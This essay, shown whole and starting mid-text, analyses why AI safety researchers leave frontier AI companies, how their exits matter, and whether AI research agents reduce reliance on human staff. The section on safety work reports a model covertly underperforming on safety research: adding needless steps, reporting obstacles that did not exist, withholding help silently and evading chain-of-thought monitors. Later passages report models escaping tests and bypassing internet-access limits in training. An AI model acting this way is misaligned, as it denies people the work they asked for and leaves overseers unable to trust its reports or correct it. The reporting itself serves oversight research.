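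The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts one of Hirschman's examples, Nigeria's railways. Businesses with cargo to ship were the customers most likely to protest about bad service, but they switched to trucks. The government subsidised the railways, so managers didn't much mind the lost revenue, and they no longer heard from their most vocal customers.

An AI company that loses a safety researcher is in a similar position. It loses little revenue, and it also loses someone who argued for caution. Losing someone who trains its models hurts the company more, because it may fall behind its rivals. Capability researchers therefore probably put more pressure on a company by leaving than safety researchers do.

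The threat of leaving can also give employees more influence over their employer. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that top researchers have great leverage because they are so scarce. Employees said they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation to backing a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. But executives had their own reasons to change course, including a political backlash and a wish to shape rules they thought were coming anyway. And OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni the day before Curi's article appeared.

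*Taking Voice Seriously*, an article written about 50 years after Hirschman's book, argues that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily or can't leave at all, but respond less when members can leave only by giving up a lot. Managers would therefore have less reason to listen to a safety researcher who would lose unvested shares, or access to the models they study, than to a star researcher with several job offers.

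Managers may even welcome a critic's departure. Hirschman noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into voluntary exile, according to strategy+business' *Exit strategies*.

### Where they went

According to *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024), Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 over concerns that it was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Anthropic's existence then made it easier for others to leave OpenAI. In a passage quoted by Seliger, Hirschman linked how quickly quality-conscious customers leave to whether a better substitute is available, even at a higher price. Anthropic gave safety researchers at OpenAI a substitute that also paid well.

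Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024, saying he would "continue the superalignment mission" there. Lazzaro thought his new job sounded almost identical to the old one. John Schulman made the same move in August but left Anthropic about six months later and joined Thinking Machines Lab, so counting only his first move would overstate what Anthropic gained.

Others left the companies that build frontier models. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, started the nonprofit from which METR grew and later worked for the US AI Safety Institute. Joe Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR in August 2026. That autumn, New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left. According to a Chinese summary of the interviews, 不懂经 (2026), *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, some former employees had founded independent auditors such as AVERI, and one interviewee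 thought research on unemployment would go better outside a company.

| Who left | Destination | Safety work afterwards | Access to unreleased frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | A new AI company | Continued, alongside building models | Lost, until they trained their own |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | Continued almost unchanged | Kept, through the new employer |
| Joe Benton | METR | Continued from outside | Only what companies allow |
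| Paul Christiano | A nonprofit, then government | Continued from outside | Only what companies allow |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | A forecasting group | Changed to forecasting | Lost |
| Mrinank Sharma | Writing, perhaps a poetry degree | No announced plan to continue | Lost |

Losing access matters less for Kokotajlo's forecasts than for research on how unreleased models reason. What former employees know about a company's models also goes out of date quickly, so they are most useful to outsiders in the first months after they leave.

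### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 drew far more attention than any of these moves, although he was not a responsible AI worker. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. A friend had once tried to persuade him to stop doing pretraining because it might be dangerous, but he carried on, according to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile carried by Hindustan Times.

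He told Axios that Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their shares become theirs to keep. He left after four. He still had shares in OpenAI, which he called "blood money" in November. According to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he was reluctant to part with them at first, but then promised to give everything they earn to AI safety organisations. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, though the OpenAI shares made it easier to afford.

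Coxon's post on X accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing because they believed any rival would be less responsible. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety and was worried about what competition would make it do later. So he disclosed no wrongdoing, and he rejects the label "whistleblower".

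Colleagues, including Evan Hubinger, confirmed his main factual claim, that people building AI fear it. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He added that researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align them. Benton also agreed. Lichtenberg described him as an Anthropic researcher, but Benton had already left for METR.

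Exit and voice each made the other more effective in this case. Hubinger and Marks would probably have had a much smaller audience without a resignation to respond to, and critics could have dismissed Coxon more easily if nobody still at Anthropic had supported him.

### What his post caused

Coxon's post got more than 170 million views in about a week, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Leike's 2024 resignation post got 6.1 million, and Sharma's in February 2026 got about 1 million. Television channels interviewed Coxon, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Within days, leaders of rival AI companies agreed that development should slow down. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised evaluators more access to OpenAI. Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord. On 5 October, Coxon testified at a New York City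 Council hearing where company executives also appeared, according to News.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026).

Several of these changes had begun before he resigned. Anthropic had called in June for the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. In July, employees of several AI companies signed the letter on pacing, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from tests. Both companies then paused some evaluations, Fortune (2026) reported. The Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI a separate reason to promise evaluators more access.

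The public was also more receptive. Polls cited by Lichtenberg found that most Americans had turned against new data centres in February and March. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) also pointed to a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and to Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast, released the same day as the post. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal in advance. Lambert suspected Coxon had also asked advocacy groups to spread the post, but thought nobody had expected such a response.

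Seven months before Coxon, Sharma left the same company with a similar warning and got less than 1% of the views, so a resignation was not enough by itself. The circumstances were not enough either, since the July letter had not produced such a quick response from politicians in both parties. Coxon's post most likely drew attention to the issue sooner than some later event would have, though whether by weeks or by years is a guess.

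The number of views is also no evidence that he was right. Lichtenberg cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim, true or false, more plausible because they keep hearing it.

Public attention did not lead to binding national rules in the weeks after the post. Congress was unlikely to pass any AI law before the new year, according to Understanding AI. The White House Accord is voluntary.

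### Does leaving help?

People who leave can tell the public things that a company would not publish. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI around the start of October, gave more specific information than Coxon had. He had led transparency work on the safety team and overseen safety reports for 12 major launches (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). In an Atlantic essay quoted in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (thezvi), he wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had, as far as he knew, never met a colleague with experience of keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. Outsiders can check that claim and OpenAI can respond by hiring such people, but it now has to write its safety reports without him.

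People who leave can also put pressure on employers. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety to keep top researchers. Leavers can also start organisations that companies would not have set up, as METR's history suggests.

But if the most worried people all move to the most careful company, the companies that may need safety staff most will have the fewest. In the earlier example of a careful and a careless company, a person who joins the careful company's 119 safety staff removes about 0.21 points of its avoidable risk. Suppose that person leaves an eleven-person team at the careless company, and the two companies pose equal risk. If the careless company's managers accept a fifth of the team's proposals, it loses 0.38 points of risk reduction, and the move makes the two companies less safe overall. If they accept only a twentieth, it loses 0.10 points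 and the move helps.

A new company can also speed up the race. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, there would be one fewer leading company for the others to chase, and they might have strengthened the case for caution inside OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. But safety researchers would not have had Anthropic to move to, and there would have been no Anthropic offer to evaluators for Altman to match. Google and others would probably have competed hard anyway. It's unclear whether the founders' departure made AI safer.

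### Should safety researchers work there at all?

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that safety teams do harm even when their research is good. A visible safety team makes a company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers. Research on dangerous capabilities can also give colleagues ideas for building them. If this is right, departures from these teams reduce risk.

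In a reply, Benjamin of 80,000 Hours wrote that working at such a company can be the best career step for some people, even in a job outside safety. Another reader argued that if a careful person turns down a safety job, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the company will look just as responsible. The same reader thought colleagues' beliefs tend to converge, so a persuasive person can make a whole company more cautious. Engineers might persuade colleagues better than safety staff because a worried engineer is harder to dismiss as someone paid to worry, which is consistent with the reaction to Coxon.

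The argument about replacements also weakens the case for staying, because a person who stays adds little if the next applicant would do the job almost as well. The argument is weaker when many people leave together, since a company can't find a hundred good replacements as easily as one. The post's author similarly argued that if careers advisers stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would reconsider them at once.

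*Do you work at an AI lab?* asks staff to quit. A reader replied that humanity probably has a better chance if worried employees stay until many of them can press for a pause together, and that striking too early would only get them fired. The July letter came close to such joint pressure, and Hubinger and Marks could speak with authority in September because they were still at Anthropic. But employees who wait can always decide that the right moment has not yet come, and meanwhile their work makes the company more capable.

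### What to count

The net effect of a departure can be written as:

net effect = leaver's new work + successor's work − work the leaver would have done + change in what other people do

As an invented example, suppose a researcher who would produce 1 unit of safety work a year by staying moves to a nonprofit with less access to models and produces 0.7 there. The old employer takes six months to find a successor, who produces 0.6 units a year. In the first year, the two produce 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 unit, the same as if the researcher had stayed. From the second year, they produce 1.3 units a year, a gain of 0.3 for the field. If the employer never fills the post, the field loses 0.3 units a year.

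If a departing worker's successor comes from another safety team, that team has a vacancy to fill, and the chain continues until an employer hires someone who would otherwise not have worked in the field. Researchers would have to follow the whole chain to find out whether the field shrank. Since many juniors are looking for jobs, the chain may often end with a new person entering the field, though not one who can replace a senior supervisor.

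Changes in other people's behaviour are harder to count. Companies could check whether drafts of a new policy existed before the resignation that supposedly caused it, and pollsters could repeat old questions. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that in October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. If a poll of the same size now found 57%, the rise would probably be real, but it would reflect everything that had happened in between. Isolating Coxon's effect would take polls from just before and just after 8 September.

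The count must also include departures that nobody noticed. Suppose 100 people resign in protest and only one reaches an audience like Coxon's. The average public benefit per resignation is about a hundredth of what Coxon achieved, while up to 100 teams have each lost someone who might have objected to the next release. Coxon told the Journal that the response had surprised him, so people deciding whether to resign can't rely on a similar one.

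## Does AI that does research make human staff less of a limit?

Counting who left and who replaced them makes sense only while people do the research. If AI systems can do safety research, a company that loses a researcher could replace the lost work by buying more computing time, and the number of people would stop mattering. In the simple models of staff and resources, money would then buy both inputs. A team of 30 that lost ten people would need a bigger computing budget instead of ten recruits with the right experience.

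AI that only helps researchers isn't enough to make human staff less of a limit. If a tool triples each person's output, a team also loses three times as much work when someone leaves, unless the tool can work without that person. So it matters which parts of research AI can do alone.

### How much of the research AI does

In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Led" means the AI completed most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. AI led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

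Safety gets a larger share of this AI-driven work than of Anthropic's research in general. In the sample week in July, about 12% of the computing for AI-driven research went to safety, compared with 6% of all research computing.

METR examined Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought the true pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Researchers mainly used AI as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating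 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and someone who writes code 12 times faster may still wait days for a colleague's decision. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's own estimate, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The estimate also covers only how fast models become more capable, and that pace could double without any speed-up in safety research.

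OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028. In November 2026, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released with that rating, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Google's Sundar Pichai told investors in October that AI was already speeding up the training and release of models, according to *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist.

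### Agents that did alignment research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment from April 2026 that tested the claim more directly. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied this problem in 2023. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another.

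The scale ran from how well the weak supervisor did alone (0%) to how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours. If the weak supervisor had scored 60 points on a test and the well-trained strong model 90, the people would have reached about 67 and the agents about 89. The agents' computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, far less than a company pays an AI researcher.

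The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents did only the part of research where progress is easiest to measure. An agent can try hundreds of ideas and keep the ones that raise its score, but someone who wants to know whether a model would deceive its developers must first decide what would count as evidence.

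Anthropic also tested this kind of judgement, using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model the previous November. But in another 127 moments, when the researcher's move had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. So AI could have helped researchers avoid some mistakes, but it couldn't yet replace a good researcher's judgement.

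When AI speeds up only part of a job, the other part limits the total gain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a safety researcher spends 80% of the time on code and experiments and 20% on choosing questions and checking results. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the researcher gets about 3.6 times as much done, and choosing and checking take up 71% of the working day. Even if code and experiments took no time, the researcher would get only five times as much done. Anthropic has already run into this limit. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and human review had become a bottleneck.

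### Why a senior departure could cost more

Senior people are usually the best at choosing research questions and checking AI's work. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 said senior engineers were far more effective with AI tools than juniors. Experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is poorly designed and tell the AI what to fix, while juniors often accept code that someone has to rewrite later. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance.

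If they are right, AI makes losing a senior person more damaging. Suppose that without AI a senior researcher produces 1 unit a year and a junior 0.5, so losing the senior reduces output as much as losing two juniors. With AI, the senior produces 3.6 units, as in the example above, but the junior produces only 0.75, because so much of the junior's code needs rewriting. Losing the senior then reduces output as much as losing nearly five juniors.

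AI could also make senior staff harder to replace. Junior staff learn judgement partly by running experiments that someone else designed. If employers give those experiments to AI and hire fewer juniors, fewer people will be ready to replace the senior staff who leave in five years.

The finding may be going out of date, though. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025, when MATS did its interviews, but about as good by May 2026. If AI-written code seldom needs correcting, seniors lose one of their advantages over juniors, but they still know better what is worth building.

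AI can also make some departures less disruptive. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error at Anthropic to a thousandth of its previous rate. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, because fixing other people's bugs means keeping a lot of unfamiliar code in mind. Similar help from AI could let a successor learn software that a departing employee left undocumented much faster. But AI would help little with tacit knowledge, which the employee never wrote down.

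### When AI does worse work on safety

A company that replaces safety staff with AI also needs the AI to do safety research as well as it does other research. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on safety research than on other research. Researchers had noticed that on safety tasks Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, one project on testing whether models sabotage work was stuck for days until the researchers switched to another model.

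OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their variable and function names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, performed essentially the same on both.

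OpenAI next removed the attempts in which Astra openly refused or expressed doubts. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports the remaining gap at each step.

| Attempts counted | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| Leaving out open refusals | 5 points |
| Also leaving out written decisions to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also leaving out any ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 points |

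More than three quarters of the gap therefore remained after OpenAI removed every refusal and every written decision to hold back. This helps explain why its monitors mostly missed the behaviour, since Astra's chain of thought usually contained no obvious decision to hold back.

OpenAI's simplest explanation for the gap is that Astra is too cautious. Much safety research looks like misconduct, because researchers train models to evade monitors or write attacks to defend against them. When OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives that never appeared in the chain of thought. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that an aligned model would simply tell the user it didn't want to help.

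Whatever the cause, people noticed first, because they knew the work well enough to doubt Astra's reports. If Astra reports that missing permissions make an experiment impossible, a newcomer may drop the idea, while someone who ran a similar experiment last year will check the permissions. If the experienced person has left, the company may conclude that a good safety method doesn't work.

Random checks are a poor substitute for this knowledge. In 0.25% of the safety requests employees made in everyday use, Astra's chain of thought contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user. A reviewer would have to read about 1,200 randomly chosen safety requests for a 95% chance of finding at least one such case, and would probably still miss cases where Astra withheld help without writing down the decision.

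AI can do part of the checking. When Anthropic ran an automated Claude reviewer on its past code changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website, all of which the company's engineers had missed. Anthropic already relies on AI to choose most of the cases that human reviewers see. Its monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for more automated review, and only about 50 of those reach a person.

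OpenAI may be able to fix Astra's behaviour. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, and it disappeared when researchers subtracted the changes that one set of training examples had made to the model. They still don't know exactly what caused it. GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports and better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. In September Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, said that such monitoring had "no good substitute now", Transformer reported.

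### Training people when time is short

The value of training a new researcher depends on how long people will keep doing the research. The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without AI.

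Their simple extrapolations of recent trends give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their fuller model gives February 2027 when they fit it to METR's estimate of how much AI is now speeding up progress, and a somewhat later date when they also assume a smaller speed-up in May. METR's report was the biggest reason for the new forecast, so the forecast shares that report's uncertainty.

The AI Futures Project has often revised its forecasts. In December 2025 it moved its dates later, The Independent reported in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the latest change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

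Someone who starts in AI safety in January 2027 will almost certainly not be a senior researcher by December. MATS says only that engineers who build safety methods into products need "years of industry experience". In the table, recruits are assumed to take five years to become senior, the figure used for veterans in the earlier staffing example. A senior produces 1 unit a year, and a recruit's output rises steadily from zero to that level. For the first two years, each recruit takes up an eighth of a senior's time, as each junior did in the earlier supervision example.

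| Years until AI takes over the research | Output of a senior who stays | Output of a recruit, minus supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.25 |

If only one year remains, training the recruit slightly reduces the total work done. If two years remain, keeping one senior is worth about as much as hiring 13 recruits, and if ten remain, it's worth less than hiring one and a half. Expecting little time is therefore a reason to favour keeping present staff over training new ones, unless the recruits are useful immediately. A junior who produces half a unit of work in the first year adds 0.375 units after subtracting the time spent on supervision, even if no later work counts.

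Employers don't know which row of the table applies. If an employer thinks one year and ten years are equally likely, the recruit's expected output is 3.6 units and the senior's is 5.5. Training is still well worthwhile, because it helps if a superhuman AI researcher takes longer to arrive than forecast. An employer that stopped training in 2027 and was still waiting for one in 2032 would be badly short of trained staff.

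Retention also achieves less over a short period. In the staffing example, halving the exit rate gave the field 4% more people after one year and 22% more after five. So if the forecast is right, reducing turnover across the whole field matters less than keeping the few people who can tell whether an AI's safety research is sound. A three-month sabbatical also becomes harder to justify for an employer that expects only one more year of human research, since it takes up a quarter of that time.

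### The opposite conclusion

One could also conclude from the same forecast that staff losses will soon stop mattering. If AI does all the research from the end of 2027, a company loses about two months of work when a researcher resigns that October, and none when one resigns in 2028. A company that believed this might spend its retention bonus money on computing power instead.

This conclusion assumes that AI systems will reliably check their own safety research, or that nobody will need to check it. People who want to keep current staff assume that humans will have to judge whether the AI systems are trustworthy before handing over the work, and keep checking them afterwards.

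The definition of a superhuman AI researcher covers how much research a company gets from AI, whether or not the AI reports its results honestly. A much more capable version of Astra could therefore meet the definition and still do worse work on safety. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such a system and want the industry to pause or slow down, so their forecast is a poor reason to stop worrying about who leaves. Anthropic expects that if models come to build their successors, most of the remaining human work will be overseeing the models and verifying what they do.

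People may not be able to keep up with that work even if nobody leaves. Suppose ten reviewers can each check five results a week and the AI produces 500 a week. They can check 10% of the results, or 8% if two reviewers leave. If the AI produces 5,000 a week, they can check 1%, or 0.8% if two leave. That loss looks trivial if the reviewers pick results at random, but it could be serious if the two who left were the ones who knew which results to doubt.

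## Can careful staff be kept, or relied on less?

A company seldom knows in advance which reviewers' departures would do serious harm. It can try to keep all its experienced safety staff, or organise the work so that losing any one of them does less harm.

Attempts to keep people also test whether retention is a bottleneck. If a company raises its safety staff's pay, changes nothing else, and half as many leave, then retention is a separate problem that money can solve. If fewer leave only once managers start acting on the team's findings, then people were leaving because managers ignored those findings, and that limited safety work more than the departures did.

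In the model with partial substitution, if a bonus keeps 20 people on a team of 100, output is 12% higher than if they had left. If managers instead act on twice as many findings, and the 20 stay for that reason, output is 124% higher. Most of that gain would have come even if the 20 had left.

### Pay, rest and better working conditions

In the few cases outsiders can see, high pay has mostly failed to keep people in their roles. OpenAI offered up to $555,000 for a head of Preparedness, and the person it hired moved to other work at the company after about six months. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested. But people who stay for the money don't announce it, so these cases understate how well pay works. No frontier AI company has published exit rates for safety staff before and after a raise.

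Nor has any of them published data on whether counselling or extra leave keeps safety staff, so the best evidence comes from other jobs. In 2017, Panagioti and colleagues pooled 19 controlled studies of ways to reduce burnout among doctors. Support for individuals, such as mindfulness training, reduced burnout by 0.18 standard deviations. Changes to the organisation, such as lighter schedules or better teamwork, reduced it by 0.45. If burnout scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor who got individual support ended up less burnt out than 57% of those who got no help, compared with 67% for organisational changes.

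In William Fleming's 2024 study of 46,336 British workers, people who had used individual support such as wellbeing apps or resilience training were no better off than colleagues who hadn't. Unhappy people may be more likely to sign up, which would hide a benefit, but the result gives employers little reason to expect much from these programmes.

A company can sometimes change working conditions without changing its incentives. A manager can add a fourth person to an overworked team of three, or schedule ethics reviews a month before launch instead of a week, while the company competes as hard as before. Retention is therefore partly a separate problem from incentives, except when people object to the speed of the releases.

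### Authority, resources and freedom to publish

OpenAI has given a committee of its board the power to delay releases. In September 2024, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair of this Safety and Security Committee, and Obsolete reported that Sam Altman was no longer a member. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release. The committee changes gave no new power to the staff who run safety tests. They also didn't stop Miles Brundage and Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead at the time, from leaving within about two months of Kolter's appointment, though the two may already have decided to go.

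More recently, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment research, joined the company's board, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*. His return shows that a safety researcher who leaves can come back with more authority.

The main attempt to guarantee resources was OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team. According to Lawfare, the most likely explanation for the team's end was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The promise was also badly designed, because it covered four years with no yearly minimum. OpenAI could have delivered nothing for three years without technically breaking it. If a company promised a fixed share every quarter and published the figures, staff could see within months whether it was keeping the promise.

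Freedom to publish matters to some people. Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he resigned partly because he wanted more of it, and more independence. He later founded AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits. Nobody has measured whether looser publication rules keep researchers from leaving. But Anthropic now lets some evaluators publish findings about it without its approval, which may make outside jobs more attractive.

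### Protecting people who speak

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had earned, often most of what the company had paid them. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported the terms, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. It released former employees from the promise unless it had made the same promise to them.

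Such a contract can improve retention while making a company less safe. Employees who can't afford to leave and speak out may stay and keep quiet, so managers hear fewer objections.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop bans on criticism about risk, support open criticism, and set up anonymous channels for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law wasn't enough because it mostly protects reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

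Legislators have since dealt with part of this.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Covers the EU's AI Act from August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act |
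| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

California's law has gaps. Coxon probably wouldn't have qualified for protection, because he trained models and was not responsible for assessing their risks. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to external evaluators such as METR. It therefore might not cover a dispute over what an employee told METR, like the one that preceded the October dismissals at OpenAI. The European directive sometimes protects people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report. The Senate bill will probably lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

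These laws are too new for anyone to know whether they make staff more willing to speak. California's attorney general must publish yearly totals of the reports received, starting in 2027. A low total would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that employees have few concerns or that they don't trust the law.

### Robinson's essay

David Robinson, who led the writing of the current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, complained that safety at the company depended too much on people not making mistakes. In October 2026 he published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he wrote that AI companies should copy nuclear plants and airports by planning slowly and carefully and building in "layers of redundancy". Human error is inevitable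 in such places, and the extra layers keep it from causing a disaster.

OpenAI releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards, a practice it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that trial and error guarantees some errors, and that a company might not get a second chance after losing control of a very capable model.

One of his examples, described by Globes, involved an OpenAI model that got around limits on its internet access during training. The monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff, so stopping the model depended on a person responding in time. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, has several separate sensors and can shut itself down without waiting for an operator.

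OpenAI replied that it pauses training and holds models back when it needs to slow down. The comparison with reactors is also limited, because backup systems work best against failures that somebody has thought of. Engineers know fairly well how a reactor fails, and they learned much of it from accidents, but nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI model might misbehave.

Robinson, who left OpenAI, thought he should have stayed and fought to change its culture, but he also thought the company's pace made this next to impossible (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). More pay or a sabbatical would not have solved that problem.

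### What redundancy can do about departures

Having a second person who can run an important test protects a safety team well against ordinary turnover but poorly against a mass departure. Suppose 15% of the team leaves each year. If only one person knows how to run the test, the chance of losing that knowledge within a year is 15%. If two people know and they leave independently of each other, the chance falls to 2.25%. But if 14 people leave a group of 30, as Kokotajlo estimated happened at OpenAI in 2024, the chance that both are among them is 21%.

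Duplicate checks have a similar weakness. If two reviewers each miss 5% of serious faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same fault once in 400 cases. Nuclear engineers allow for failures with a common cause, such as a flood that disables two pumps. For reviewers, it might be a deadline that makes both hurry. If p is each reviewer's miss rate and β the share of misses with a common cause:

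chance that both miss = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each reviewer misses 5% of faults, and 10% of those misses have a cause that affects both reviewers, both miss about one fault in 140. A second reviewer is therefore more useful if they report to a different manager or work for a different organisation.

Duplicating reviews also takes more time from staff who are scarce. Suppose a team has time for 100 reviews, each of 100 products has one serious fault, and each review has a 95% chance of catching it. Reviewing every product once catches about 95 faults, while reviewing half of them twice catches about 50. Duplication makes a company less dependent on particular people but increases the number it needs, so it is worthwhile mainly where a single missed fault could be catastrophic.

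Written procedures need less staff time. If a rule says no model may launch without a finished test report, nobody has to risk their career by asking for one. Procedures can also preserve some of what a departing tester knows. But a company can rewrite its own rules, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it dropped a promised type of test. The rules are harder to abandon when outsiders have a right to check them. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law that requires companies to be audited against their own safety promises, according to Irwin's *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (2026).

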